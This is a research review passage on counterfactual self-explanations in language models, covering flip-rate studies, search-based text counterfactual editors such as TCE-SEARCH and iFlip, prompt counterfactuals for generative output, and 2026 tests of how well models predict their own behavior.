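In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (September 2026) tested ten open models from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on ordinary text instead of tables. The tasks were to label film reviews as positive or negative and to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Each model labeled a text, edited it minimally to reverse the label, and then labeled the edited version. The *flip rate*, the share of texts whose label changed, measures validity.

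In one condition, the model first listed the words responsible for its label and then had to change only those words. The table compares this condition with a direct request.

| Model | Reviews, direct | Reviews, words listed first | Inference, direct | Inference, words listed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 1B | 3% | 4% | 22% | 11% |
| LLaMA 3B | 44% | 46% | 21% | 25% |
| LLaMA 8B | 80% | 94% | 65% | 64% |
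| LLaMA 70B | 82% | 89% | 87% | 87% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 17% | 12% | 53% | 55% |
| Qwen 3B | 22% | 29% | 55% | 72% |
| Qwen 7B | 65% | 81% | 80% | 85% |
| Qwen 14B | 81% | 74% | 84% | 84% |
| Qwen 32B | 92% | 82% | 95% | 90% |
| Qwen 72B | 94% | 83% | 94% | 92% |

The rank correlation between model size and flip rate was 0.87 across all conditions, and each doubling in size was associated with a gain of about 12 percentage points. However, most of this gain occurred among the smaller models. Going from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters is slightly more than three doublings, which would add about 37 points at the average rate, but LLaMA's flip rate on film reviews rose by less than 3 points with the direct request.

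Larger models also tended to make a larger share of their edits within passages that people had marked as evidence for the label (correlation of 0.78 with model size). Size correlated more weakly with closeness to the original text (0.32).

Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that listing the words first makes edits smaller and more like human reasoning but lowers the flip rate. Their figures only partly support this. Listing the words first gave a higher flip rate than the direct request in 11 of 20 comparisons and a lower one in the other nine. The flip rate fell on both tasks for the three largest Qwen models, whose edits also became smaller, a trade-off like the one Mayne and colleagues found. A third condition, in which the model could see its earlier answer while editing, had the highest flip rate in 12 of the 20 cases.

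### Why only one study finds a link with size

Mayne and colleagues saw no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its counterfactuals. When asked for the smallest change on the income task, Gemma 2 27B produced valid counterfactuals 50% of the time and the larger Llama 3.3 70B only 15%. This result does not contradict the strong link with model size that Kalyvas and colleagues found.

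One reason is that the tests covered different ranges of model sizes. The smallest model in the table-based tests had 27 billion parameters, while the text-based tests included models of 1 to 3 billion that often could not make a working edit. Flip rates on text largely leveled off above 27 billion parameters.

The measures also differ, because a high flip rate does not require minimal edits, and for ordinary text nobody knows the true minimum. Kalyvas and colleagues illustrate their prompts with the review "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience." When asked directly, the model makes seven word edits to produce "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising." When it lists the words first, it makes only three, producing "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and managed to engage the audience." Both edits make the review positive, so they count equally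 towards the flip rate. The shorter edit proves that the longer one is not minimal, but three is only an upper bound on the true minimum.

The text tasks depend less than the housing task on a model's ability to predict its own answers. General knowledge that "engaging" is praise is enough to reverse almost any classifier's label, including the model's own. To find the smallest change in a house's area that changes its answer, the model has to predict where that switch happens, and general knowledge about houses does not determine that point.

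### Editors that query the model

A program that can test each candidate on the model does not need to predict where the answer switches. Each candidate that changes the class gives an upper bound on the minimum change.

Methods that search for counterfactual edits to text are older than large language models. In 2014, David Martens and Foster Provost explained document classifications by finding words whose removal would change the class. MiCE (2021) uses the classifier's gradients to choose which words to mask, then fills the gaps with a language model. Polyjuice (2021) and Tailor (2022) instead train a language model to rewrite sentences, without guaranteeing that the class changes. *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) reviews this literature, especially methods based on large language models.

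Gilo and Markovitch (2024), in *A General Search-Based Framework for Generating Textual Counterfactual Explanations*, treat the task as a search through possible texts. Their method, TCE-SEARCH, works as follows:

1. It starts with the closest training example from the target class, so it has a valid counterfactual from the beginning.
2. It makes new candidates from the original text by deleting, inserting or replacing words. Replacements come from a language model or from a list of words typical of the target class.
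3. It discards candidates that a second language model considers much less natural than the original.
4. It continues from the candidate with the lowest value of (1 − w) × g + w × h. Here g is the distance from the original text, and h measures how far the classifier's confidence in the target class is below the required level.
5. It begins with w = 1, which favors any quick route to the target class, then halves w in each round so that distance matters more. It always keeps the closest valid counterfactual found so far.

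A user can stop the search at any time and still have a valid result. More time can only improve the bound, but the search may miss the minimum because it considers only some replacements and h can steer it away from the best route. The bound is exact when a single-word edit is enough, as when "this beautifully animated epic is never dull" becomes "never entertaining".

On single-sentence film reviews, the counterfactuals from TCE-SEARCH changed the equivalent of 8.5% of the words on average, compared with 56% for Polyjuice and 66% for Tailor. On longer texts, TCE-SEARCH needed fewer word edits than MiCE for film reviews (21% against 26%) but many more for Yelp business reviews (56% against 27%). TCE-SEARCH had a larger computing budget than any competitor.

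The newest editors use a large language model to propose the changes. In *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026), one model edits the text and the classifier under study labels the result. If the label has not changed, the editing model tries again with feedback, which can be the classifier's confidence, a list of influential words, or a written critique. With a 70-billion-parameter editor and all three kinds of feedback, iFlip changed the label of 97.5% of news stories, while three earlier methods changed 42% to 64%. On the inference task, it succeeded only about 60% of the time.

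iFlip stops at the first valid counterfactual, since further rounds sometimes undo the change of label. This makes it reliable but leaves the bound loose. On the news stories, the edited texts were less similar to the originals than those from two of the three earlier methods. A simple way to tighten the bound is to restore the original words one at a time and keep each restoration that leaves the new label in place. Each pass takes one query per remaining change. Restoring a later word can make an earlier change unnecessary, so the program has to repeat the pass until it can restore nothing more. Every change that remains is then necessary given the others.

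Language models also tend to make edits that are too small to change a classifier's label. Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found in *LIME-LLM* that a model told to reverse the label may replace "terrible" with "poor" instead of "great". Their prompt therefore forbids synonyms for important words.

### What counts as a different answer

Most uses of language models produce free text instead of a label. Two replies to the same prompt can differ in every sentence, so a counterfactual needs a definition of "a different answer". Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, identify four obstacles:

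- The output is a whole document, not one of a few classes.
- The order of words in the prompt matters, while many older methods treat the input as an unordered set of features.
- The result depends on which pieces of the prompt may change and what replaces them.
- The output varies from run to run, so repeating the original prompt may produce the desired change without any edit.

One solution is to pass the output to a second classifier that tests for a chosen property, such as toxicity or political leaning. The language model and this classifier together act like an ordinary classifier. Because the output is random, the method searches for edits to the prompt that change the probability that the output has the property. It makes these edits by replacing words or sentences with a row of underscores to show that something is missing.

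The definition of r(x) then needs a threshold. If q(x) is the probability that a reply to prompt x has the property, one can define the minimum change as

r_δ(x) = min { d(x, x′) : |q(x′) − q(x)| ≥ δ }

A larger δ requires a clearer change in behavior, so raising δ cannot lower the minimum. Because q has to be estimated from samples, even an upper bound on the minimum is now subject to sampling error.

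In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) use such thresholds in CHIVE, a system that investigates surprising behavior in real conversations. An AI agent edits the prompt, samples new replies and measures how often the behavior occurs. An edit counts as changing the behavior if the rate moves by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moves by at most 15. CHIVE leaves out edits that fall in between. With 30 replies to each prompt, chance can easily produce a difference of 15 points but seldom one of 50.

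In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained code containing the function randomNum(max, min) and said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, although it returns numbers from 2 to 11. The model made this error in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", which does not change what the code does. This small edit also explains the mistake by showing that the model relied on the names instead of the arithmetic. However, the agent tries only 5 to 15 edits per behavior and does not look for the smallest one.

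### Models tested in 2026

In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (August 2026), Zeng, Assis and Wang tested newer models on questions about their own behavior. One test used a word problem whose correct answer is 623 pounds. The researchers added a note giving one person's recorded weight as 497 pounds, one less than the problem implies. With the note, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in 9 of 10 attempts, Gemini 3.1 Pro in all 10, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 3. When asked beforehand whether the note would change their answers, all three models predicted it would not.

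In another task, a model had to propose a minimal edit to a prompt that would change its own behavior. The researchers ran the edited prompt several times and counted the edit as successful if more than half the replies differed from the original behavior. For programming tasks, a reply differed if a chosen feature of the code, such as an explicit loop, appeared or disappeared.

Across nine kinds of question, they measured skill as the improvement over a rule that ignores the individual example. This correction matters because a model whose answers change in only 5% of cases would be right 95% of the time by always predicting "no change". On a scale from −1 to 1, the best of 18 models scored 0.147. As in Mayne and colleagues' study, more capable models did not always rank higher.

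Training can improve these predictions. Zeng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to raise the overall skill of models from three open families. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models to predict whether a given edit would change their behavior, and both became about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that saw only the conversation.

Neither result requires the models to have special access to their own workings. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and each other. Qwen predicted Llama's behavior as well as Llama did, and vice versa. Zeng and colleagues also found no consistent advantage for self-prediction. On this evidence, a model's claim about its own minimum change deserves no more trust than a similar claim about it from another capable model with the same information, and both claims need testing.

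Self-explanations can still be useful when the altered input is already given. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) describes a case in which GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave, but for different reasons. The researchers then altered the employee's details. Five other models all predicted GPT-5.2's new answer correctly when given its own explanation and incorrectly when given Claude's. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations also helped people make such predictions, and that how much they helped depended on how the researchers had constructed the altered inputs. These tests measure only how well explanations help predict a model's answer to a particular input. An explanation that correctly names length of service as the reason can help with that without revealing how many more years would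 have changed the prediction.
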